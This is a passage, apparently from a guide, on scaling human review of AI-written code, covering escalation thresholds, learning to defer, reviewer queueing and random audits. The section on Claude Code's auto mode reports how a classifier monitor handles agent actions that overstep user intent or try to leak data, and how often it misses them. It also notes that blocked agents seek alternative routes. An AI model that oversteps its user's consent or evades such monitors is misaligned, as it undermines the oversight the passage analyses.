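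Arbitrations rose from 3,449 with two human readers to 5,283 with the AI, an increase of 53%. They rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. The total workload still fell, because the AI did half of the initial reading. Warren and colleagues estimated that this saved 40% of reading time, counting one arbitration as five single reads, but their published counts give a figure nearer 34% on that assumption.

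Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found much the same in a simulation covering 115,973 women at five services, where arbitration reads rose by 60% and total reading time fell by 32%. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that retrospective simulations may underestimate the arbitration burden. A team that adds an AI checker to its code review can likewise expect less routine reading and more disputes, which tend to need its most experienced people.

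Replacing one human reader with the AI did reduce the share of cancers that neither reader flagged. In Warren and colleagues' study, 371 cancers were found only after the screening round, either between screens or at the next screen three years later. Neither reader had flagged about 86% of these at the original screen when both were human, compared with about 67% when one was the AI. With either pair, conflict-based routing could not have sent the unflagged cases to anyone, because the two readers agreed on them.

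Some missed cancers were not visible on the screening images. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) reports that when radiologists re-examined the earlier images of cancers that appeared between screens in a Swiss programme, 68.9% showed nothing abnormal. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports that an AI tool located only 3 of 18 cancers that screening had missed. Nine of the 18 were found by magnetic resonance imaging, so the mammograms may have shown little. Some code faults likewise don't show in the edited lines, and a second check of only those lines will miss them too.

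#### Overruling a correct flag

Sending a disagreement to an arbitrator helps only if the arbitrator decides correctly. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and 80 of these cancers surfaced later. According to Kelly and colleagues, the AI had correctly flagged about 61% of all cancers at these two centres, which comes to roughly 440 women, so the arbitrators overruled about a fifth of its correct flags.

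The arbitrators did much worse on the later cancers. The AI flagged about 105 of the 371, based on the detection rates that Warren and colleagues report, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or about three quarters. They also overruled 74% of its wrong flags (2,307 of 3,124), which spared many healthy women an unnecessary recall. The two rates are so close that the arbitrators apparently could hardly tell a correct flag from a wrong one when the cancer was not yet obvious. After arbitration, the AI arrangement found about 8% of the later cancers, compared with about 6% for two human readers.

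In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so those flags were only partly correct. The arbitrators also often had the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI does not use, and may have dismissed some flags because nothing had changed.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found a similar reluctance in a trial with 54,991 women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the figures. Radiologists meeting to settle disputed cases recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Cancer was found in 22% of the recalled women in the AI's group and 3.4% in the radiologist's. A hundred flags from the AI alone therefore led to about one cancer, twice as many as a hundred from a single radiologist,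 even though the AI's cases were recalled a third as often. Only longer follow-up can show how many cancers the radiologists dismissed at these meetings.

### Confidence thresholds

A team can also send a change to a person when a model's risk score for it passes a set level. Under the escalation rule, the right level is *p* = *r*/(*cL*), where *r* is the cost of a review, *c* is the catch rate and *L* is the damage the change could do. For a $25 review with a 60% catch rate, that is about 4% for a change that could do $1,000 of damage and about 0.04% for one that could do $100,000. A single threshold for all changes will waste review time on those that could do little damage or let through those that could do a lot.

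Lowering the threshold for review adds cases that are less and less likely to be harmful, so the yield of the added cases is more useful than the average yield. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on an AI that served as an extra reader and sent 1,345 women's cases to additional arbitration, which led to 11 cancer diagnoses. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases and found 10 of the 11 cancers, or about one in every 90 cases. The other 449 cases yielded one cancer. In cancer screening, finding that one may well justify the effort, especially as most of the extra readings were quick, but a team reviewing routine code changes might decide otherwise.

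A model can score cases well overall and still give some a confident score that is wrong. In Germany, an AI tool tagged 56.7% of 461,818 mammography examinations as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). When a radiologist marked an examination as normal but the tool scored it as highly suspicious, the tool prompted the radiologist to look again. Among the women whose radiologists used the tool, this prompt appeared 2,233 times and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 prompts. Radiologists also took 8,032 cases that the tool had tagged as normal to a consensus meeting and found 20 cancers, or about one in 400 cases. A system that cleared every case tagged as normal without human review would have missed those cancers.

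Thresholds also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues set theirs on data from 2016, then ran the AI at two London services in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the AI's shares fell to 6.7% and 10%. Too many flags are easy to notice. If the scores had drifted the other way, fewer cases would have reached a person, and the scheme would have seemed to be running more smoothly. A new version of a coding agent is a good reason to recheck the threshold, because it could shift the scores of the agent's changes in either direction.

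### Learning to defer

A threshold takes no account of whether a person would do any better with the case. In *learning to defer*, researchers train a model to hand over the cases that people judge better than it does. For a change *x*, let *y* be the right decision (approve or reject), *m*(*x*) the model's decision, *d*(*x*) the person's decision, and *q*(*x*) the chance that the model hands the change over. Training looks for the *m* and *q* that minimise

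E[ (1 − *q*(*x*)) · 1{*m*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *q*(*x*) · 1{*d*(*x*) ≠ *y*} ].

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over all changes. The formula gives the overall error rate of the model and the person combined. The best policy is to hand a change to the person whenever they are less likely than the model to get it wrong. A hard change that the reviewer would find just as hard stays with the model, whereas a confidence threshold would escalate it.

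The standard formula counts all errors equally, which doesn't suit the review of changes. Suppose the model would release a change and is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer with catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f* is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, so handing the change over reduces errors only when *pc* exceeds (1 − *p*)*f*. With the example's 60% catch rate and a 3% false alarm rate, review reduces errors for flagged changes (7% against 2.7%) but not for unflagged ones (0.2% against 3%). A model trained this way would never escalate an unflagged change, even one that could destroy a database. Weighting the two kinds of error by *L* and *K*, and adding *r* for each review, gives the earlier escalation rule with its allowance for false alarms.

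#### Adding a limit on human capacity

To limit reviewers' workload, researchers add a constraint such as E[*q*(*x*)] ≤ *b*, where *b* is the share of changes that people can read (10% in the example). The usual technique is to minimise the error rate plus *λ*(E[*q*(*x*)] − *b*), where *λ* is the penalty for each handover. The model then hands over a change only if doing so cuts the chance of error by more than *λ*, which is in effect the benefit of the last available review. Training raises *λ* when the model hands over too much and lowers it when reviewers have time to spare.

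A fixed limit assumes that the hundredth review of the day is as good as the tenth. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its model counts the cases it has given the person, whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and drops towards 70%. The model must keep the number of handovers between a lower and an upper limit, with a separate penalty for breaking each. It learns to save a tiring expert for the cases that matter most, and it outperformed earlier methods on four sets of images. But the experts were simulated, and their accuracy followed the type of curve that the method was designed for. The results show that such a model can exploit fatigue of a known form, but they don't establish that real reviewers tire in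 that way.

Other versions deal with several reviewers or with a backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a method by Alves and colleagues that gives each expert their own workload limit. The paper's own method raises the penalty for handing over a case as the queue grows, and it receives the right answer only after the expert has reviewed the case. The method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates, as the work goes on, what each person or model is good at and keeps each within a long-run limit.

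All of these methods need data that few software teams have. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, most such systems learn from past cases with both the right answer and an expert's decision. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) aims to reduce the number of expert decisions needed for training, because they are expensive. Harmful changes are rare, and nobody knows the right answer for most of those that got through. Planted tests provide both the answer and the decision, but a team of five could hardly run enough of them to train a model. For most teams, a rough table of *p*, *c* and *L* for a few types of change is probably a better start than a trained model.

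### How Claude Code's auto mode routes actions

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier, and many people now use it without having chosen to. It has been the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan since Claude Code version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The agent's proposed actions fall into three tiers. The first contains tools that can't alter anything, such as file reading and search, and anything else the user has chosen to allow. These run immediately, without a check. The second covers writing and editing files inside the project folder. These actions also run without one, because the user can inspect and undo them later with version control. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A classifier decides whether to allow these based on the user's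 messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
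|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff (10,000): share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (52): share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (1,000): share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but lets through roughly ten more of every hundred overreaching actions. Whether it is worth using depends on how common such actions are and how much harm they do. If one action in 10,000 were overreaching, the second stage would be worth using as long as a missed one did less than about 7,800 times as much harm as a mistaken block. That is likely for a deleted scratch file but not for a deleted production database.

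The 0.4% is also the closest available estimate of the false alarm rate that goes with the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's later experiment, although the two figures come from different data and probably from different versions of the classifier. The 17% is much less certain because it is based on only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Extra context has helped with deliberate attacks. After a trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about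 the project and its data, and the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Vague requests are harder still. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed 81% of the overreaching actions, partly because file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something, never reached the classifier. The test was much tougher than ordinary use, so it doesn't contradict the 17%. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), version 2.1.288 still exempted file edits inside the project.

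When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Control returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms alone would seldom reach either limit. If each ordinary action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked by mistake, twenty blocks would take about 5,000 actions, and any given run of three actions would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. Real false alarms probably cluster, since an agent may need the same blocked step repeatedly. Even so, reaching a limit usually means that the agent keeps attempting something the rules forbid.

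The limit therefore selects for persistence rather than danger. If the classifier allows a single disastrous action, the user is never asked about it, even though only the user knows whether they agreed to it. By the logic of learning to defer, these questions of consent should go to the user, but they are hard to separate from the rest. Asking about everything the quick filter flags would mean a prompt for about one in twelve ordinary actions, and users already approve 97% of prompts.

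## Planning reviewer capacity

A team needs enough reviewer time to read the changes it picks for review, whatever rule it uses to pick them. *Utilisation* is the review time that arriving work needs, divided by the review time available. In the worked example, the checker flags 60 changes a day. If the team also audits 20 unflagged ones, it has 80 reviews to do. At 15 minutes each, they take 1,200 of the reviewers' 1,500 available minutes, so utilisation is 80%.

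The other 300 minutes provide less spare capacity than they appear to, because changes arrive at irregular times and some take far longer to read than others. Sometimes all five reviewers are busy while changes pile up. At other times two or three have nothing to review, and they can't save that free time for changes that arrive later.

### How waiting times grow

The usual way to estimate the wait is the Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges. Suppose *k* reviewers share one queue and a review takes *s* minutes on average. Let *a* be the number of changes arriving per minute times *s*, which is the average number of reviewers the work keeps busy. Utilisation *u* is then *a*/*k*. The chance that a new change finds every reviewer busy is

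*P* = *T* / (*S* + *T*),

where *T* = *a*ᵏ / (*k*! × (1 − *u*)) and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)!.

The average wait before a review starts is *P* × *s* / (*k* × (1 − *u*)). For the example team, *k* is 5, *s* is 15 and *a* is 4, so *P* is about 55% and the average wait is about 8 minutes. The wait climbs steeply as *u* nears 1, because the formula divides by 1 − *u*.

| Utilisation | Reviews a day | Changes that have to wait | Average wait, one shared queue | Average wait, a separate queue for each reviewer |
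|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24% | 2 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 80% | 80 | 55% | 8 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 90 | 76% | 23 minutes | 135 minutes |
| 95% | 95 | 88% | 53 minutes | 285 minutes |

A 25% rise in volume, from 1,000 to 1,250 changes a day, takes the team from 80% to 95% of its capacity and makes the average wait more than six times as long. At a 6% flag rate, 1,250 changes produce 75 escalations, and the 20 daily audits bring the total to 95 reviews. The team reaches full capacity at about 1,333 changes a day, or at about 1,667 if it drops the audits and reads only escalations. Above that volume, the queue grows every day.

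Erlang C assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are long, with the standard deviation of review times equal to their mean, that any reviewer can take any change, and that nobody withdraws a change because the wait is too long. The minutes count only working time, so a change that arrives in the evening also has to wait until morning.

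Code review breaks most of these assumptions, usually in ways that lengthen the wait. The last column of the table shows the wait if each change goes to one particular reviewer, for example because only that person knows the code. At 80% utilisation, it is an hour instead of 8 minutes. Agents also tend to submit work in bursts. If all 60 escalations are already in the queue when the five reviewers start work, the average wait is over 80 minutes, even though the day's utilisation is the same.

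Uneven review times have a similar effect. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the formula for a single queue with one server, where the average wait is

*u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *s*.

Here *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 under the Erlang C assumption. Multiplying the Erlang C wait by the same factor, (1 + *v*)/2, gives a reasonable approximation for several reviewers. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 105. The mean is still 15 minutes, but *v* is 4, and the wait at 80% utilisation rises from 8 minutes to about 21.

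Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI-written work to have this uneven pattern, because most of it needs only a short check while a few errors are missed and need long repairs later. In their illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. An AI draft takes half an hour to check, and 15% of drafts later need rework, which brings the average to 51 minutes. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is about 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because the saving in average time then outweighs the greater unevenness. The figures are invented, so they show only that average time per task can fall while waits get longer.

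Rework also adds to utilisation. If reviewers send back a share *q* of what they read and every revised version needs another full review, 80 new changes a day become 80/(1 − *q*) reviews. Utilisation is then 89% if they send back one in ten and 100% if they send back one in five. Second reviews are usually quicker than full reviews, but repairing harmful changes that get through also takes time. In the example, about 5.8 harmful changes get through each day. If all of them are found and the same five people repair them, an average of 52 minutes per repair would use up the 300 spare minutes.

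#### Why a busy reviewer checks less

At 80% utilisation, one more review a day adds a little over an hour to the combined waiting time of all the day's changes, and at 95% it adds about 25 hours. Under the escalation rule in the previous section, delay counts against reviewing a change, so a change must be riskier to be worth reading when the queue is full.

Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each draft, judges the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. The reviewer should let a draft through unread if that chance is below *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the loss from the delay that a unit of review time adds to the queue, *κ* is how fast reading removes errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. If risky drafts become more common, checking takes longer, the queue grows, and *θ* rises. In one of their simulated cases, this raised the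 threshold from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer read fewer of the doubtful drafts even though there were more of them.

In the model, even a conscientious reviewer who cares about colleagues' waiting time will behave this way, without any tiredness or automation bias. Loss of attention over a long session adds to the effect.

### What happened when volume tripled

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this kind of overload at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

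The company reached its target in the tenth month. By comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusting for company-wide changes in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of roughly 1.5 times to AI. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into more pieces.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
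|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A *silent approval* is an approval with no written comment. The share of changes that got only a silent approval stayed at about half, so the number of silent approvals roughly tripled. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave twice as many silent approvals.

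Commented reviews fell from 39% to 21% of the total, but volume was 3.1 times as high, so there were about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. Reviewers seem to have each kept doing roughly the same amount of detailed review, while most of the extra changes went without it. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, since their share rose from 11% to 32%.

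The example's team could not have handled such growth by working as before. At 3,100 changes a day, it would need to do 206 reviews (186 escalations and 20 audits), but one and a half times as many reviewers could do only 150. Twelve reviewers sharing one queue could handle the load, with an average wait of about 5 minutes. Tripling the team would take 15 reviewers, but fewer are needed because a larger pool is less likely to have everyone busy at once.

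#### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

The company's merge rate slipped only from 91% to 85%, and its *revert rate* (the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality stayed the same.

The merge rate, like any approval rate, can stay high because reviewers have become less strict. Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging, but rapid growth in volume lowers the measured revert rate. Suppose engineers revert 2% of changes, always two months after merging, and volume grows by 10% a month, which triples it in a year. Each month's reverts then come from the smaller batch merged two months earlier, so they equal only about 1.65% of the current month's changes. Many harmful changes are also never reverted. Engineers may fix them with a new change,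 or they may go unnoticed for a long time, and the data did not cover incidents or how hard the code had become to maintain.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging. Within a week, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. The data did not list the files each change had touched, so the researchers could not tell whether a given fix repaired the earlier change.

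All this evidence comes from one company with unusually generous AI budgets, and the review figures are trends with no comparison group. Public projects may be moving the other way. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of GitHub repositories merging all their agent-written pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Those repositories had no target to meet, and many may have been trying agents for the first time in 2025.

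### Longer review times at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees, using records of 300 million work events from 2021 to March 2026. They compared each company before and after it adopted AI tools. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which companies completed whole features did not change by a statistically significant amount.

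TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request and sent nearly twice the share of them back for corrections. The companies moved people into reviewing, which raised the share of employees who review by 14%.

By Little's law, the average number of open items in a steady system equals the arrival rate times the average time each item stays open. With 23% more pull requests staying open 49% longer, about 83% more are open at any moment. Yet pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 8%, because there were more reviewers. Either reviewers were already near capacity, where an 8% increase can lengthen waits considerably, or each change took more work. The extra comments and corrections suggest that more work per change was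 at least part of the reason.

The companies that Chen and Stratton studied therefore seem to have kept reading changes and let the review queue grow, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied kept changes moving by reviewing fewer of them in detail. Automated review was also less important in the Harvard data. About 80% of the companies used some form of it by March 2026, but UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments.

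*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests on GitHub merge faster on average than human ones. This doesn't contradict the longer times inside companies, because a change can merge quickly when nobody else has to approve it, and because the paper compares agents' changes with human ones rather than merge times before and after agents arrived. At one company, He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, even though the company had begun to approve some of them automatically.

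### Whether review is the bottleneck

According to Gergely, engineering directors have been saying since January 2026 that the bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Octopus Deploy, a company that sells software for releasing code, disagrees. It asks teams to count the changes that have passed review but have not yet reached users. If there are many, it argues, faster review would only add to them, and the bottleneck is a later step, such as manual testing or a meeting of a change approval board. Octopus Deploy says 92% of teams release in batches, but gives no source for the figure.

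A pile of approved changes is weaker evidence than this suggests. A company that releases every Friday has several days' worth of approved changes waiting on Thursday, and all of them go out the next day. Faster review would add more changes to Friday's release, so review could still be limiting output. Slow release is the limit only if the number of approved changes left after each release keeps growing. The argument is stronger for delay. If an approved change waits three days for its release, saving an hour of review makes little difference to the user.

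O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* blames product decisions, design reviews, testing and compliance as well as releases. It cites data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, showing heavy activity on separate copies of the code but flat or declining activity on the main version. Slow review or slow tests could explain that pattern, but slow releases alone can't easily explain it, because changes are merged before they are released. In a June 2026 talk, Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, named code review, verification and security as her team's new bottlenecks, and singled out the systems that build and test the code.

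*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%. The paper estimates an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's work and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with that elasticity and equal weights on the two, doubling AI's work raises output by 21%, and no amount of AI work can raise it by more than 26% without more human effort. But human effort here includes every later stage, so the estimate doesn't measure review separately.

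The Harvard result doesn't identify the cause either. Companies might be finishing no more features because changes wait for review, or because nobody has decided what to build next. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, listed several such explanations for the result in an earlier version of the paper, including that companies mostly use AI for bug backlogs and other low-risk work.

To check whether review is its bottleneck, a company can record when each change is opened, first reviewed, approved, merged, released and switched on for users. The bottleneck is likely the stage whose queue keeps growing while later stages have spare capacity. For more convincing evidence, the company could run a trial that gives some randomly chosen teams extra review hours for two months, lets others release more often, and counts the finished features that reach users. If the extra review hours make no difference,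 review was not the bottleneck for those teams.

Whether review is the stage that limits output matters for how fast a company ships, but less for how safe its review is. Reviewers can be overloaded, and miss more as a result, even when another stage limits output.

### Responses to overload

The table starts from the example's team at 1,250 changes a day, when utilisation is 95% and the average wait is 53 minutes, and shows the effect of each response separately. The waits come from the same formula or a close variant.

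| Response | Average wait | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth reviewer | 6 minutes | Five hours a day of that person's other work |
| At most ten changes in review or waiting | 5 minutes | About one in ten of the changes due for review, which it turns away |
| Slowing the generator to 1,000 changes a day | 8 minutes | 250 changes a day |
| Changes half the size | 26 minutes | Extra reading time for each half |
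| Automated checks that settle 15 of the 75 escalations | 8 minutes | Human judgement on those 15 |
| No random audits | 6 minutes | Nearly all evidence about unflagged changes |
| Reviews of 12 minutes instead of 15 | 5 minutes | An unknown part of the catch rate |

Adding a reviewer at this point increases the staff by 20% and cuts the wait by almost 90%, but the new reviewer needs to be able to find the faults. Someone who has never worked on the code may shorten the queue mainly by approving changes. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest measuring capacity by the hours of the senior people who handle the hard cases, because those hours usually run out first.

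A limit on open changes protects reviewers but doesn't otherwise improve output. It works best when an agent that reaches the limit stops and waits, so that it doesn't build further work on changes nobody has read. Resubmitting the changes only moves the queue. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a strict version in Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone not already trusted. This must turn away some good contributions. Limiting the number of changes also encourages people to pack more into each one, so a team should watch the size of changes as well.

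How much is lost by slowing the generator depends on which changes are dropped. At 95% utilisation, each extra review adds about 25 hours of waiting for everyone else, so a small tidying-up edit that triggers a review probably isn't worth submitting. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) proposes using written specifications to restrict what the AI may generate, which should reduce the volume of code and the number of faults in it. This is more attractive than a uniform cut in output, but one of the reviewers may well have to write the specifications.

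Teams are often advised to make smaller changes. This helps a team that has time to spare, because it shortens the wait for each piece and makes review times more even. But a reviewer has to work out the context for every piece. At 95% utilisation the team has only 75 spare minutes a day for 190 half-sized reviews, so an extra 24 seconds on each would use all of them. At 80% it could spend almost two extra minutes on each. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, describes another problem with splitting. When an enormous pull request was broken up, the parts blocked one another and produced merge conflicts.

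Automated checks before submission save the most reviewer time when they prevent second reviews. Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer called Bugbot for its own developers. It reports that reviewers then asked for 39% fewer changes and that output more than doubled. The time from opening to merging still rose, which Jellyfish attributes to twice as many pull requests competing for the same reviewers. This is one company's account of its own teams, but the result is plausible because people submit more when a check makes submitting easier. A good check also removes the obvious faults, so the harmful changes that remain are rarer and harder to find, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

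A team can decide to automatically release escalations with a low *pcL*, the expected loss that a review prevents. Audits stop only about one harmful change every 26 working days, but putting escalations ahead of them in the queue is a better first step than dropping them. At 95% utilisation, escalations then wait about 11 minutes and audits about three and a half hours. The longer wait does no harm if the audited changes are already live. However, the audits may never get done, so the team should track how many it completes.

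He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output. Someone is then responsible for the decision, and others can check it against the results. When reviews are cut from 15 minutes to 12, nobody is accountable because the change usually happens one reviewer at a time.

### Signs that reviewers are lowering their standards

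Waiting times can fall because reviewers read less carefully as well as because there are more of them, so a shorter queue alone doesn't show that capacity is adequate. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a commented human review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume of changes rose sharply. The overall figure fell because the share of merged changes that got a commented review dropped from a peak of about 48% to 21%.

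A team should therefore measure waiting times separately for each depth of review and track silent approvals per reviewer. Neither the number of silent approvals nor the number of commented reviews is very informative by itself, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading and a comment can be trivial. But if silent approvals double while commented reviews stay level, as happened at that company, reviewers have probably reached the limit of what they can read properly.

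Comparing rejection rates in busy and quiet periods gives a sharper test. Changes of the same type and source should be about as risky when the queue is long as when it is short, so if reviewers reject 12% of them on quiet days and 6% on busy ones, they are probably applying a different standard. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 350 reviews in each group, or about nine working days for the example's team if half its days are busy. The comparison has to stay within one type of change, since a day may be busy only because an agent submitted a large batch of safe, repetitive edits.

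Planted tests can show directly whether the catch rate falls when the queue is long, but they take more time. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate on quiet days from a 40% rate on busy days takes about 190 tests in all, or 95 working days at two tests a day.

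## Setting the rate of random audits

An organisation that reads only escalated changes can't work out its escape rate, however good its reviewers are. In the worked example, reviewers stop 4.2 harmful changes a day among the 60 that the checker flags. If their catch rate on planted tests is 60%, the team can infer that 7 harmful changes a day reach the reviewers (4.2/0.6) and that 2.8 get through. But the team can't tell whether the other 940 changes include 3 harmful ones or 30. Its queue, rejections and test results would look the same either way, though the escape rate would be about 0.6% in one case and 3.3% in the other.

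Automatic release makes this problem worse over time. *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026), from PagerDuty, which sells incident-alert software, describes letting an agent merge one kind of change automatically after people have approved enough of its work without corrections. Reviewers then stop producing the approval data that justified the decision, unless random audits continue to supply some of it.

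### Measuring harm and removing it

An organisation might audit changes at random to estimate how many harmful ones get past its checks, to notice when that number rises, or to remove the harmful changes. The same audits can serve all three purposes, but not equally well.

Random audits stop very little of the harm from unflagged changes. At 20 audits a day, the auditors in the example read a harmful change about once in 16 working days and stop 1.3% of this harm, at a cost of roughly $13,000 per harmful change stopped. The share stopped is the sampling rate times the catch rate. To stop 30%, the team would have to audit half of all unflagged changes, which would take about 118 hours a day. Audits done after release can only shorten the harm, not prevent it.

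Random audits are better at detecting a large rise in harmful changes. Suppose the team investigates whenever auditors find at least two harmful changes in a block of 200 audits, which takes ten working days.

| Harmful share of unflagged changes | Chance of an alarm in a ten-day block |
|---|---|
| 0.32% (the usual rate) | 6% |
| 0.64% (double) | 18% |
| 3.2% (ten times) | 90% |

This rule gives a false alarm about once every 175 working days, which most teams could tolerate. It would probably detect a tenfold rise within two weeks, but would take 56 working days on average to detect a doubling.

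*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses similar arithmetic for a different type of audit, in which auditors question the people responsible for AI-written research work to find out whether they understand it. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability *d* is ln(1 − *d*)/ln(1 − *p*). A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail and 90 if 5% would.

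At the example's 0.32%, the same formula gives about 1,440 audits, or 2,400 if auditors catch 60% of failures. Small random samples are good at exposing common failures, which may well include poor understanding. For rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit, but they still want a portion of the audits to be random or stratified so that trends over time are meaningful.

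### The rule of three

Suppose auditors read *n* changes and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of changes is harmful and the auditors recognise every one, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples above 30, as a reminder that an observed complication rate of zero can mean little. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations may still have an underlying death rate of 3%.

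With 400 clean audits, the upper bound on the rate of harmful changes is 0.75%. If auditors catch only a share *c* of harmful changes, the bound after *n* clean audits becomes 3/(*nc*), which is 1.25% for a catch rate of 60%. Because the catch rate is an estimate, a cautious team might use the lower end of its margin of error. If that is 50%, the bound is 1.5%. Teams should estimate the catch rate from planted tests in the audit queue itself, where harmful changes are rarer.

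A clean result is also quite likely when some changes are harmful. At the example's true rate of 0.32%, auditors who catch every harmful change they review would still have a 28% chance of finding none in 400 changes. Auditors who catch 60% would have a 46% chance. In both cases, a manager who concluded from the clean result that there were no harmful changes would be wrong.

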